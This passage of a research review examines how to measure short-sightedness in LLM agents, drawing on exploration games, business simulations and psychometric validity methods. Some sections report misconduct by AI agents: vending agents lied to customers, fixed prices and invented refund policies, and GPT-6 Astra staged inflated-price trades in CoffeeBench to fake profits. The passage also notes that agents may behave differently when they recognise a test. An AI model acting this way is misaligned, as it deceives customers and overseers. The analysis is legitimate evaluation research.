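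JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same total number of steps among several separate attempts and kept the best result. They proved that this cannot help an agent that already searches optimally in these games, but it helped the models. Each new attempt starts without what earlier attempts found in the prompt, so the improvement fits the idea that models get stuck on what they have already seen.

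Models can stop exploring early even when they have only two options. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The models tended to settle on one helper within a few rounds and stay with it, sometimes choosing the worse one. However, always using the worse helper loses only about five correct answers in 50 rounds. In larger tests with several agents, models told to balance exploring and exploiting often did worse than if they had chosen at random.

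Some recent models explore well enough to finish a game. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on grid maps where they had to find hidden items and visit them in the right order. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. The researchers counted moves that no sensible strategy would include, such as circling through squares the agent had already seen while others remained unexplored. The rate of these exploration errors accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while failures to use known information accounted for less than 1%.

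Part of that relationship follows from the rules, because an agent cannot finish without finding the items. As with the marshmallow game, we also cannot rank the strongest models by success, because their scores were perfect, although Park and colleagues could still see differences in the routes the models took.

### Traps for agents that don't look ahead

Exploration games hide the payoffs. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* instead tests foresight where a complete map is available. Agents answer questions by following links in a database of facts. To find the country where a film's director was born, for instance, an agent might go from the film to the director, then to a birthplace and then to a country. The researchers compare four ways of choosing the next link:

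- The single-step strategy takes the link with the highest immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores so far.
- Lookahead simulates two steps before it chooses.
- FLARE, the paper's own method, simulates many routes up to three steps long and uses their results to choose the next move.

The paper proves that an agent that follows immediate scores can do arbitrarily badly. If the score ranks action a above action b, it is possible to design a problem in which a leads nowhere and b leads to a payoff of M one step later. An agent that follows the score gets 0, however large M is. An agent that checks one step further chooses b. Beam search that keeps eight routes can also fail, because nine decoys with higher scores would push the right route off its list.

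Looking further ahead does not remove the problem. If an agent looks k steps ahead, the designer can put each payoff k + 1 steps away. In a game of H steps, the agent can then miss at least (H − 1)/(k + 1) payoffs, rounded down. With 21 steps and a lookahead of four, that is four payoffs. The proof concerns the worst problem anyone could design for a given score, so it doesn't show that such problems are common. If the score accurately reflected long-term value, as a strong chess player's intuition partly does, taking the highest-scoring action would work very well.

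The experiment measured how often each strategy began with a myopic trap, a tempting first move with poor prospects, and what happened afterwards. Averaged over three sets of questions, the results were:

| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Found the answer after an error | Average step of the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Beam search | 72% | 11% | 2.0 |
| Lookahead | 24% | 22% | 2.8 |
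| FLARE | 18% | 30% | 3.2 |

Beam search chose more traps than the single-step strategy but answered more questions correctly on all three sets, so the trap rate is not a substitute for measuring success.

The researchers also forced each strategy's first move. All the strategies performed equally well after a correct first move, and all of them failed after starting with a trap. This supports the claim that poor performance comes mostly from the first move, although the paper reports no figures for the test.

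The paper goes further and concludes that reasoning is not planning, but this depends on how it defines reasoning. It treats a reasoning agent as one that always takes the action with the highest immediate score, and the single-step strategy applies this rule. The researchers imposed this greedy rule on the model rather than discovering it there. The strategy's trap rate is also partly built in, because a move counts as a trap only if it ranks near the top on the same score that the strategy follows.

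Many real agents choose one step at a time, and the paper also tests a more natural version of this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 61.3% of tasks with ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning and acting. Adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But an agent trained with reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's explicit search. Training can apparently make up for most of what step-by-step reasoning lacked here, so the weakness is not inherent to reasoning.

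### Telling inability from preference

Forcing a good first move improves the result whatever made the agent choose badly, so it can't distinguish poor foresight from impatience. Suppose action A gives a reward of 3 now and 0 at the next step, while action B gives 1 now and 10 at the next step. An agent that doesn't look ahead compares only the immediate rewards and takes A. An impatient agent may know about the later reward of 10 and still take A. If δ is its discount factor for one step, it values A at 3 and B at 1 + 10δ, so it prefers A whenever δ is below 0.2.

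As with the button, stating all four payoffs should lead the agent without lookahead to switch to B, while the impatient agent keeps choosing A. If the agent instead receives all its payoffs together at the end, the impatient agent has no reason to prefer A, but the agent without lookahead still chooses A if it has to work out the second payoff for itself.

| Version of the game | Agent without lookahead | Impatient agent (δ = 0.1) |
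|---|---|---|
| Agent must work out the later payoff; each payoff arrives when earned | A | A |
| Prompt states every payoff; each payoff arrives when earned | B | A |
| Agent must work out the later payoff; everything arrives at the end | A | B |
| Prompt states every payoff; everything arrives at the end | B | B |

Real models will not behave this neatly, so a researcher would compare how often they choose B in each version. If a model chose B in 30% of runs of the first version, 90% when the prompt stated every payoff and 35% when everything arrived at the end, poor foresight would explain most of its mistakes. If the second and third figures were swapped, impatience would be the better explanation. A model that still chose A in the last version would have some other problem, such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first.

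With these payoffs the test only detects extreme impatience, because even an agent with a δ of 0.5 takes B once it knows about the 10. Smaller later payoffs reveal milder impatience. If B's second payoff is x, the agent is indifferent when δ = 2/x, so an x of 4 tests whether δ is below 0.5 and an x of 2.5 tests whether it is below 0.8. Distrust could still lead a patient agent to take A, as it can in the marshmallow test, so the agent should first play a few rounds in which it receives the promised payoffs.

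The same approach works for exploration. The researcher could offer the agent two plans before a bandit game of 50 rounds. One pays an average of 0.7 in every round, as a greedy strategy might. The other pays 0.5 for the first ten rounds and 0.9 for the remaining 40, as an exploring strategy might. The totals are 35 and 41, and only an agent with a discount factor below about 0.94 per round should choose the first plan. If a model chooses the second plan when offered both but then plays greedily in the game, impatience is unlikely to be the reason.

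## Long business simulations and real work

Running a business takes hundreds of decisions, compared with a few moves in a short game, and many of them cost money weeks before they earn any. Researchers have built simulated companies to test how agents handle this. Most agents do badly, but a poor final score can have many causes, so it is weak evidence of short-sightedness unless researchers also examine the decisions behind it.

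Suppose an advertising campaign costs $10,000 today and brings in $3,000 at the end of each of the next five months. It earns $15,000 in total, so a patient agent that can afford it should buy it. An agent with a monthly discount factor of δ values the income at 3,000 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴ + δ⁵), which exceeds $10,000 only if δ is above about 0.87. An agent that refuses may be more impatient than that, but it may also have failed to foresee the income, or it may need the $10,000 for wages. If the simulation ends after three months, the campaign brings in only $9,000, so refusing is correct.

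### A software company over 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash it holds at the end. If its balance drops below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run stops.

Advertising and product development cost money immediately, while customers pay monthly. Research projects take days or weeks and may improve the product less than expected. Showing adverts inside the product earns money every day but makes the product worse, so more customers leave later.

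Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results:

| Agent | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
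| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with, and none matched the rule-based program, which uses no language model. The program keeps its prices fixed, sells to one group of customers and spends the same amount on that group every day unless cash runs low. The comparison favours the program, however, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same simulated market and kept the best. The program also has the best advertising channel for its customers built in, while the models had to work this out from sales data.

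### Measuring early investment

A more direct measure of short-sightedness would be the share of its starting cash that an agent invests early on. The rule-based program spends about $194,000 on development and advertising in its first 30 days, or 19% of its starting cash. An agent that invested 3% over the same period would look short-sighted by comparison.

But investing more is not always better. Each day, the simulator improves the product for a chosen customer group in proportion to log(1 + x/5,000), where x is that day's spending in dollars. Doubling x from $6,000 to $12,000 yields only 55% more improvement. An agent's investment should therefore be compared with what the best policy would invest, but nobody knows the best policy for CEO-Bench. Chen and colleagues estimate that the most anyone could earn is roughly $2.2 billion, but that figure is based on a plan to spend $40,000 a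 day on general development alone, which would use up the starting cash in 25 days.

Researchers could avoid this problem by copying the simulation partway through a run and spending an extra $50,000 on development in only one copy. The same program would then run both copies to day 500. If the extra spending raised the final balance, the agent had missed a worthwhile investment. CEO-Bench suits this method because separate random number generators drive its different parts, which makes it easier to keep random events the same in both copies.

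A missed investment alone doesn't show why the agent missed it. CEO-Bench provides some evidence because agents also had to forecast each week what their cash balance would be four weeks later. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller forecasting errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, the three models that went bankrupt in every run. Poor foresight is a plausible explanation for those three models' missed investments. Impatience would be a more plausible explanation if an agent correctly forecast a gain from investing and still refused to invest.

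### The same company over 50 days

Chen and colleagues also told agents to maximise their cash over only 50 days, and no model they tested finished above $1 million. If the models had failed over 500 days only because they neglected the distant future, they should have done well over 50 days. A low score on the 500-day version is therefore not, by itself, evidence of short-sightedness.

It is harder to say how badly the models did over 50 days. The company starts with no customers, so it has little time to earn back what it spends on finding them. An agent that spent almost nothing would end just below $1 million, and that may be close to the best possible result. A 50-day score for the rule-based program would have helped to settle this, but Chen and colleagues don't give one.

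Comparing the 50-day and 500-day versions could be more useful than running either alone, because an agent that takes the future into account should invest less in the shorter one. If it invests 20% of its cash in the first month of both, it is ignoring how much time it has left. If it invests 5% in the short version and 20% in the long one, it is adjusting to the horizon, even if it manages the company badly. This comparison doesn't require knowing the best policy.

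### Similar balances from different policies

In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished within about 10% of each other, but they ran their companies very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers fastest, then gradually let their number fall to zero by day 420. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week.

CEO-Bench counts nothing after day 500, so running the company down before then can be good planning. An agent that kept improving the product for the sake of customers on day 501 would lower its own score. The benchmark therefore rewards agents for planning ahead up to day 500 and being indifferent to what happens afterwards. To test whether an agent is indifferent by default, researchers could tell it in some runs that a new manager will take over on day 501, and record how many customers the company has at the handover.

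Different policies can also produce similarly low scores. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. Both finished with almost nothing, but only Opus 4.7 seems to have been unwilling to invest. Its caution could be mistaken for patience, because the patient choice in a money questionnaire is to wait for a larger sum, whereas holding on to cash here means giving up later income.

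### Investing early in other simulations

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) gives the clearest report of agents failing to invest early. It adapts a board game in which players trade resources, convert them into other resources and bid for permanent assets such as technologies. Players do best if they buy productive assets early and turn the output into points late. The paper describes an agent whose decisions looked reasonable turn by turn, but which acquired too few assets early and had little to convert at the end. It presents this failure as typical, but gives only one example and doesn't report how often it occurred. The models tested, which include GPT-4o mini and GPT-5, are also no longer the strongest.

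A test here should log how much of its bidding currency, called ships, an agent spends on productive assets in the first few turns. This could be compared with the spending of a program that knows what each asset will produce. Feng and colleagues also criticise agents for paying more than the listed value for ships. But ships buy assets that keep producing for the rest of the game, so an agent that overpays for them early may be trying to invest. Judging agents only by trade prices might penalise the more far-sighted one.

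In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a startup for a simulated year and chooses which clients to work for. The early investment is in client relationships. Completing a client's tasks builds trust, which eventually halves the work that client's tasks require, but slightly erodes trust with the other clients. Three of the 12 models ended with more than $1 million on average, while seven ended with less than the $200,000 they started with. The best models concentrated on one or two clients early and pulled ahead after about 60 days.

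A suitable measure would be how often an agent turns down a better-paid task to keep building trust with a client. If a new client offers $10,000 and a familiar one offers $8,000, choosing the familiar one costs $2,000 now but saves work later. The prompt explains how trust works, so the agent can't be excused for not knowing the rule. However, about a third of the clients secretly inflate the work after the agent accepts a task, so it is sensible to try several at first, and the measure would be fair only once the agent has had a chance to learn which ones are reliable.

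Failure to spot these dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and that failure has little to do with time preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time, but it accepted four on the next turn and averaged about seven at once. He et al. treat this as a gap between reasoning and action. They may be right, but their prompt told agents to run several tasks at once when possible, so the model may have been following instructions.

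*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents raise money before they need it. It put agents in charge of a company's finances for 132 simulated months, and only 16% of runs survived to the end. Money arrives one to six months after a successful request, with each delay equally likely, so an agent that waits until it has three months of cash left will run out half the time, even if investors agree. How many months of cash an agent has left when it first asks for money would be a better measure of foresight than survival, which also depends on luck and market conditions.

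*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by having each run a coffee roaster for 90 days in a market where other agents ran two farms, two shops and a rival roaster. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, averaging $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. A roaster can invest $2,500 once to raise its daily limit from 50 kg of green coffee to 90 kg. The models did this in only one of 24 runs.

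Most of these agents may have been right not to buy the upgrade, even though that looks like neglect of the future. Together, the farms can produce at most 80 kg a day. A roaster that buys half of this needs to roast only 40 kg, so the upgrade gives it no useful roasting capacity. If it somehow bought everything, the upgrade would let it roast an extra 30 kg a day. If green coffee costs $5 per kg plus $3 for roasting, each kilogram yields 0.85 kg of roasted coffee, and roasted coffee sells for $15 per kg, the extra profit would be 0.85 × 15 − 8 = $4.75 per kilogram of green coffee, or about $143 a day. The upgrade would then pay for itself in 18 days. It also adds storage, which might help before a festival that quadruples demand.

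### Refused refunds and inflated profits

In a Harvard Business School study, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung had 20 models run a simulated vending machine for a year with the goal of maximising profit. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that agents lied to customers, fixed prices with competitors and invented policies to avoid giving refunds. The agents also paid a fee for the text they generated, so reasoning cost them money. In their reasoning logs, some went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most requests, often without reading them. Soltes compares this to "myopic and biased behaviors" in people.

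Refusing a refund is unfair to the customer, but it is short-sighted only if it costs the business more later. If refusing a $3 refund loses a customer who would have brought in another $20 of profit, it is a mistake. If customers keep buying anyway, refusing increases profit in the long run too. Harvard Gazette does not mention any effect on later sales. In another run of the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It might have earned more by paying the refunds, but the record suggests that ignoring complaints did not cost much.

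Researchers could use refunds to test for short-sightedness by making unhappy customers stop buying in some runs but not in others, and giving the agent sales data that show the difference. A far-sighted agent that cared only about profit would pay more refunds in the runs where refusing them loses customers. An agent that paid refunds equally often in both kinds of run might be honest, careless or short-sighted, depending on how often it paid them.

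CoffeeBench provides stronger evidence that behaviour depends on what the score counts. In a 30-day version, Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would lose their jobs if they missed a profit target of $8,000. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, each sold the other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000, with payment due after the run. Each could then report almost $12,000 of profit, while the kilogram it had bought stayed on its books at the purchase price, so the loss would appear only after day 30.

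The two agents traded at inflated prices in all three runs. When Sugiura and colleagues changed the rules so that overpriced stock lost its value at the end of the run, the agents did so in one of three. The same model therefore looked more short-sighted when the scoring left out the later loss. Adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, removed the trades at inflated prices.

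The target alone does not explain the behaviour, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 faced the same targets and never took part. In a similar test with a revenue target, it refused because the trade had no economic substance. The difference between the models seems to be one of honesty rather than concern for the future.

### Effects of agent software

A language model needs other software to act as an agent. This software, often called a harness, connects the model to its tools and controls what it can remember. An agent may abandon a long-term plan simply because its harness has deleted the plan.

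In CEO-Bench, the harness clears the agent's history at the start of every simulated week and keeps only the standing instructions and a file of the agent's own notes. When Chen and colleagues replaced this harness with Claude Code for Claude Fable 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, both models acted less often and ended with less money. They suspect that the built-in instructions of Claude Code and Codex, which are mainly programming tools, were a poor fit for running a company.

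More memory does not always help. YC-Bench normally keeps the last 20 turns. Keeping 30 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds by 123% but cut GPT-5.4's completed tasks by more than 60%. In CoffeeBench, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $12,194 with one harness and $5,577 with another. Each average comes from only three runs with widely varying results, so the gap could be chance, but it is large enough that scores should always be reported with the name of the harness. The amount of reasoning matters too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 at its highest setting and $3,705 at its lowest.

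None of these changes affects a model's attitude to the future. If the share of cash that an agent invests early varies as much as its score does, that share reflects the combination of model and harness rather than the model alone.

### When the agent knows it is a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the prompts in YC-Bench and CoffeeBench tell agents outright that they are in a simulation. An agent could reasonably conclude that no real customer will suffer and that nothing happens after the last day. Its choices would then reveal little about how it would treat a real company's future.

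A more specific risk is that a model recognises the events in a simulation and remembers what came next. Han and colleagues used real economic history in their simulation, so they removed company names and replaced the dates to stop agents from drawing on what they knew about events such as the Covid-19 pandemic. This prevents a model from looking far-sighted just by remembering what happened, but it doesn't hide that the company is fictional.

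Researchers could measure the effect by giving an agent the same accounts and investment decision twice, describing the company first as simulated and then as real. If the agent invests 20% of its cash in the first case and 5% in the second, the simulation poorly predicts its behaviour in real work. The second description would have to be convincing, and a capable model might detect that it is false.

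### Quick fixes in code

Programming involves a similar choice between saving time now and saving it later. Suppose an agent can add a feature in 10 minutes by copying a block of code, or in 40 minutes by reorganising the program so that no copy is needed. If the copy adds 15 minutes to every later change, the quick fix will have taken more time in total by the third change.

Many coding tests can't detect short-sighted behaviour. In SWE-bench, for instance, agents fix problems in real software projects, but He and colleagues point out that each task is independent of the others. The agent therefore never has to build on its own earlier shortcuts. A better test would give it a series of requests for the same program. A second agent, the same for every model tested, should make the later changes, so that weak programming isn't mistaken for the effects of messy code. The score should be how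 long those changes take.

Even then, a quick fix might reflect the agent's instructions rather than a lack of foresight. If the agent is scored only on whether the program works today, the 10-minute solution is the right one. In half of the runs, researchers could tell the agent that five more changes are coming and that the work they take will count toward its score. An agent that reorganises the code only in those runs can plan ahead when it has a reason to. If it copies the code in both kinds of run, it may be unable to see the problem, or it may have learned a habit in training that instructions do not easily change.

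### Help now and weaker performance later

An AI assistant can also be short-sighted about its users' interests, giving them answers that help now but leave them less able to manage alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first two trials, participants solved fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar but lost access without warning before the last three problems. The others worked alone throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and payment didn't depend on correct answers.

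With the assistant, people solved more problems and skipped fewer. The pattern reversed on the last three:

| | Had used AI | Had worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| First trial: solved | 57% | 74% |
| First trial: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Second trial: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Second trial: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass by copying its answers. In the second trial, they instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took beforehand without help. The difference in problems solved was smaller but still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not significant.

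In the second trial's AI group, participants who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

An earlier trial with about 1,000 high-school students found a larger reversal. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that access to GPT-4 raised their performance in practice by 48% but lowered their later exam results by 17%. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), by contrast, AI help improved people's results in a game and made no reliable difference after it was removed. Those who did better with help tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −.31), perhaps because weaker players relied on it more.

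Liu and colleagues call current assistants short-sighted collaborators because developers optimise them for immediate, complete answers. Their trials show how such help affects people but do not test how an assistant weighs the future. The researchers gave the assistant the solution to every problem in advance so that people could get answers immediately. If the assistant did not know a test was coming, it had no later loss to consider. In the high-school trial, a version of the assistant designed as a tutor did less harm, which suggests that instructions matter a lot.

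To test the assistant itself, researchers could have one user mention an exam tomorrow that they must take without AI, and another say that they need a single answer for a form and will never need the skill again. They would log how often the assistant gives each user the full solution. An assistant with foresight should give the first user more hints. If it gives both users the full answer, adding an instruction to prioritise learning would help to show why. If the assistant then switches to hints, it is able to give them, and was probably following a default that its developers had rewarded.

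### Whether proxy scores predict any of this

None of the business studies above checks whether a proxy test predicts business behaviour, for example whether models that choose the later payment in a money question also invest more in a simulated company. Chen and colleagues found that better forecasts were associated with higher balances, and He and colleagues found that keeping notes was the best predictor of success. But both studies measured the predictor and the outcome in the same runs, so neither shows that a separate test can predict what an agent will do.

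A rough comparison is possible for three Claude models that took both CEO-Bench and the choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years:

| Model | Chose the later payment | Best final cash in CEO-Bench | Average days before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | $71,000 | 414 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62% | $60,000 | 286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | $38,000 | 419 |

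The first two columns of figures rank the three models in the same order, but this would happen by chance one time in six, and the differences in cash are tiny for companies that started with $1 million. The order also changes if the outcome is how long the company lasted. The most patient model in the money test was the one that protected its cash instead of investing it.

A proper study would need many more than 12 models. With only 12, a correlation has to exceed about .58 to be statistically significant, and general ability could produce one that large without any link to short-sightedness. The outcome should be a logged decision, such as the share of cash invested in the first month, and researchers should choose it before they see the results.

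It is also uncertain how well simulations predict real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine simulation, set up a real shop in Anthropic's office partly to find out. Its first manager, Claude Sonnet 3.7, sold goods at a loss and turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. Refusing the $100 was a poor decision but not obviously short-sighted, since it gave up immediate money for no clear later gain. About a year on, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better than the AI now running the machine. He has an interest in saying so, and one shop that improved over time can't show whether the models that do best in simulation also do best in real work.

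## Do the tests agree across models?

If questionnaires, money choices, waiting games and simulated businesses all measure short-sightedness, a model that looks patient on one should look patient on the others. No one appears to have given several of these tests to the same models and reported how the scores correlate, although such a study may exist outside the AI preprint literature. Studies of other traits suggest that it would be easy to get wrong, because models' scores often correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait being tested.

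### What a single trait would predict

The simplest explanation for agreement between tests is the one-factor model:

score = loading × trait + noise

The trait is a model's patience, which stays the same across tests. The loading is how strongly a test's score depends on that trait, and the noise is everything else that affects the score, including random variation and quirks of wording. If the trait and the scores all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a test's loading is its correlation with the trait. The correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings, if their noise is unrelated. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should have a correlation of 0.40.

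Three tests are usually too few to check this, because some set of three loadings will reproduce most sets of three positive correlations. Four tests allow a real check. Suppose that their loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5:

| Pair | Correlation | Remaining pair | Correlation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.168 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.48 | 2 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.168 |
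| 1 and 4 | 0.40 | 2 and 3 | 0.42 | 0.168 |

The products are equal because each one multiplies the same four loadings. Now suppose two money questionnaires correlate at 0.6 with each other, and so do two games, but each questionnaire correlates at only 0.1 with each game. The products are then 0.36, 0.01 and 0.01, a pattern that two traits can produce but one can't.

Contreras used a weaker check that works with three measures. If one factor underlies all three and no loading is negative, each correlation must be at least as large as the product of the other two. For responsiveness, AI judges' ratings correlated .53 with self-reports and .59 with people's ratings, so self-reports and people's ratings should have correlated at least about .3, but they correlated only .18. With only 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance.

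Researchers usually estimate loadings by factor analysis, which fits a few underlying scores, called factors, to reproduce the table of correlations. Even a perfect fit doesn't show what a factor measures. It might be patience, general ability or a habit of picking the second option.

### Patience and risk-taking, each measured three ways

Campbell and Fiske's 1959 table helps rule out some of these alternatives. It requires at least two traits and at least two methods, with every method applied to every trait. The example below uses invented correlations for patience and risk-taking. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each test's results agree with those from a repeat of the same test.

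| | Patience: questionnaire | Patience: choices | Patience: game | Risk: questionnaire | Risk: choices | Risk: game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience: questionnaire | (.90) | | | | | |
| Patience: choices | .36 | (.70) | | | | |
| Patience: game | .30 | .30 | (.50) | | | |
| Risk: questionnaire | .49 | .02 | .03 | (.90) | | |
| Risk: choices | .01 | .09 | .02 | .36 | (.70) | |
| Risk: game | .03 | .00 | .04 | .30 | .30 | (.50) |

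The three patience tests correlate with each other at .30 to .36, which is some evidence of convergent validity. By comparison, patience and risk tests in different formats have correlations close to zero. The two choice tests and the two games also look sound, because the patience and risk versions correlate at only .09 and .04 despite sharing a format.

The patience questionnaire correlates more strongly with the risk questionnaire (.49) than with any of the other patience tests (.36 at most). Something about the questionnaire format, perhaps a tendency to agree with any statement, must affect the scores more than either trait does.

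Risk-taking is a useful second trait to measure because doubt about a later payment can look like impatience. The two traits could themselves be related, so a modest correlation between them in every test format wouldn't count against the tests.

Format effects this large do occur in language models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and safety concepts such as refusal. For a subset of the benchmarks, they estimated how much the agreement between two benchmarks depended on a shared concept and how much on a shared scoring format. Format mattered about twice as much (a coefficient of .275, against .138 for concept). When they only distinguished benchmarks graded by a language model from all the others, the coefficient for format rose to .526, and sharing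 a concept no longer predicted greater agreement. Some tests of myopia also use a language model to grade free answers, so they might agree with each other only because they are graded the same way.

Changing only a test's scenario does not make it a new method. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a drone, prioritise patients and invest money. In each task, the model first rated the danger and then chose an action from an ordered scale. The medical and financial tasks ranked all six models in the same order from most cautious to boldest, which would happen by chance one time in 720. The drone task ranked five of them in that order too, but Grok 4, the most cautious model in the other two tasks, was the boldest.

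That one model reduced the rank correlation between the drone task and the others from 1.00 to .33. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a stable attitude to risk. The agreement between tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance, but all three used the same two-step format, so a model's habit of choosing from one end of the scale could have contributed.

### How noise and small samples hide agreement

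Two tests of the same trait can disagree because each is noisy. If the error in one is unrelated to the error in the other, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose that patience in money choices and patience in a waiting game really correlate at 0.7, and that the tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.38. A researcher can recover the 0.7 by dividing 0.38 by √(0.6 × 0.5). When Contreras made this correction, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71.

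The correction does not make the estimate more certain. To find a 95% interval for a correlation r, statisticians usually convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(N − 3) for N subjects. With r = 0.38 and 25 models, z is 0.40 and its standard error is 0.21, so the interval for z runs from −0.02 to 0.82. Converting back gives an interval of −0.02 to 0.67 for the correlation, and dividing both ends by √0.30 corrects this to −0.03 to 1.22. The results would therefore be consistent with both no relationship and a perfect one.

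An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38 would require about 52 unrelated models. Lengthening the tests is easier than finding that many models. Making a test n times as long raises its reliability from R to nR/(1 + (n − 1)R). If both tests were four times as long, their reliabilities would rise from 0.6 to 0.86 and from 0.5 to 0.80, and the expected correlation would rise from 0.38 to 0.58. About 21 models would then be enough.

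This works only if the extra questions vary whatever causes the error. Running the same prompt 100 times averages out randomness in the model's answers, but not the effect of the prompt's wording. The setting also matters. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,200 scenarios covering 20 habits, some of them close to short-sightedness, such as acting without forethought and giving up early. The scenarios used four settings, in which the model chose for itself, advised a user about daily life, advised on a task or carried out the task.

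Within a single setting, a model's 20 scores from half of the scenarios correlated .93 on average with its scores from the other half. Between settings, the average correlation was .76, ranging from .37 to .97. First-person choices and task settings agreed least, at .63. Someone who tested models only with first-person choices would see a reliability of .93 and might greatly overestimate how well the scores describe how an agent behaves when working on tasks.

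Even the .76 doesn't show that models rank in the same order in both settings, because it compares the shape of each model's own profile. Suppose model A makes the rash choice in 10% of health scenarios and 60% of leisure scenarios when it chooses for itself, and in 20% and 70% when it carries out a task. Model B has the same figures with the settings reversed. Each model's profile keeps its shape, but B is rasher than A when choosing for itself and less rash when carrying out a task.

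### General ability as a rival explanation

Two tests could also correlate only because capable models do well on both. Researchers can estimate how much agreement is left among equally capable models with a partial correlation. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁g and r₂g are their correlations with general ability, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²))

If the tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.7 each with ability, their correlation after controlling for ability is (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02. The original correlation would then be almost no evidence for a shared trait beyond ability.

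A noisy measure of ability would hide this. If the ability test had a reliability of 0.8, its correlations with the other two tests would fall from 0.7 to about 0.63. The partial correlation would then be 0.18, and the researcher might mistake the remaining effect of ability for patience.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* shows how much of this overlap to expect. Across 4,395 open models, scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks had an average correlation of .64, even though the tasks ranged from detecting sarcasm to identifying shapes from code. Adjusting for each model's number of parameters lowered the average to .48. Parameter count is only a rough stand-in for ability, explaining 12% to 52% of the variation in scores depending on the task, so a good deal of the remaining correlation probably still reflects ability. Some of it may also come from the shared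 multiple-choice format.

In a factor analysis of the same data using ordinary scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. After a rescaling that allowed for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near the maximum, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. Whether factor analysis suggests that models have one dominant trait can therefore depend on how a researcher scales the scores.

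Whether to hold ability fixed depends on what myopia means. If it means poor foresight, ability is partly what the test is supposed to measure, and controlling for it removes some of the short-sightedness, whereas if it means time preference, ability is a confounder. The fairest approach is to report the correlations with and without ability held fixed, and to say which meaning the test is for.

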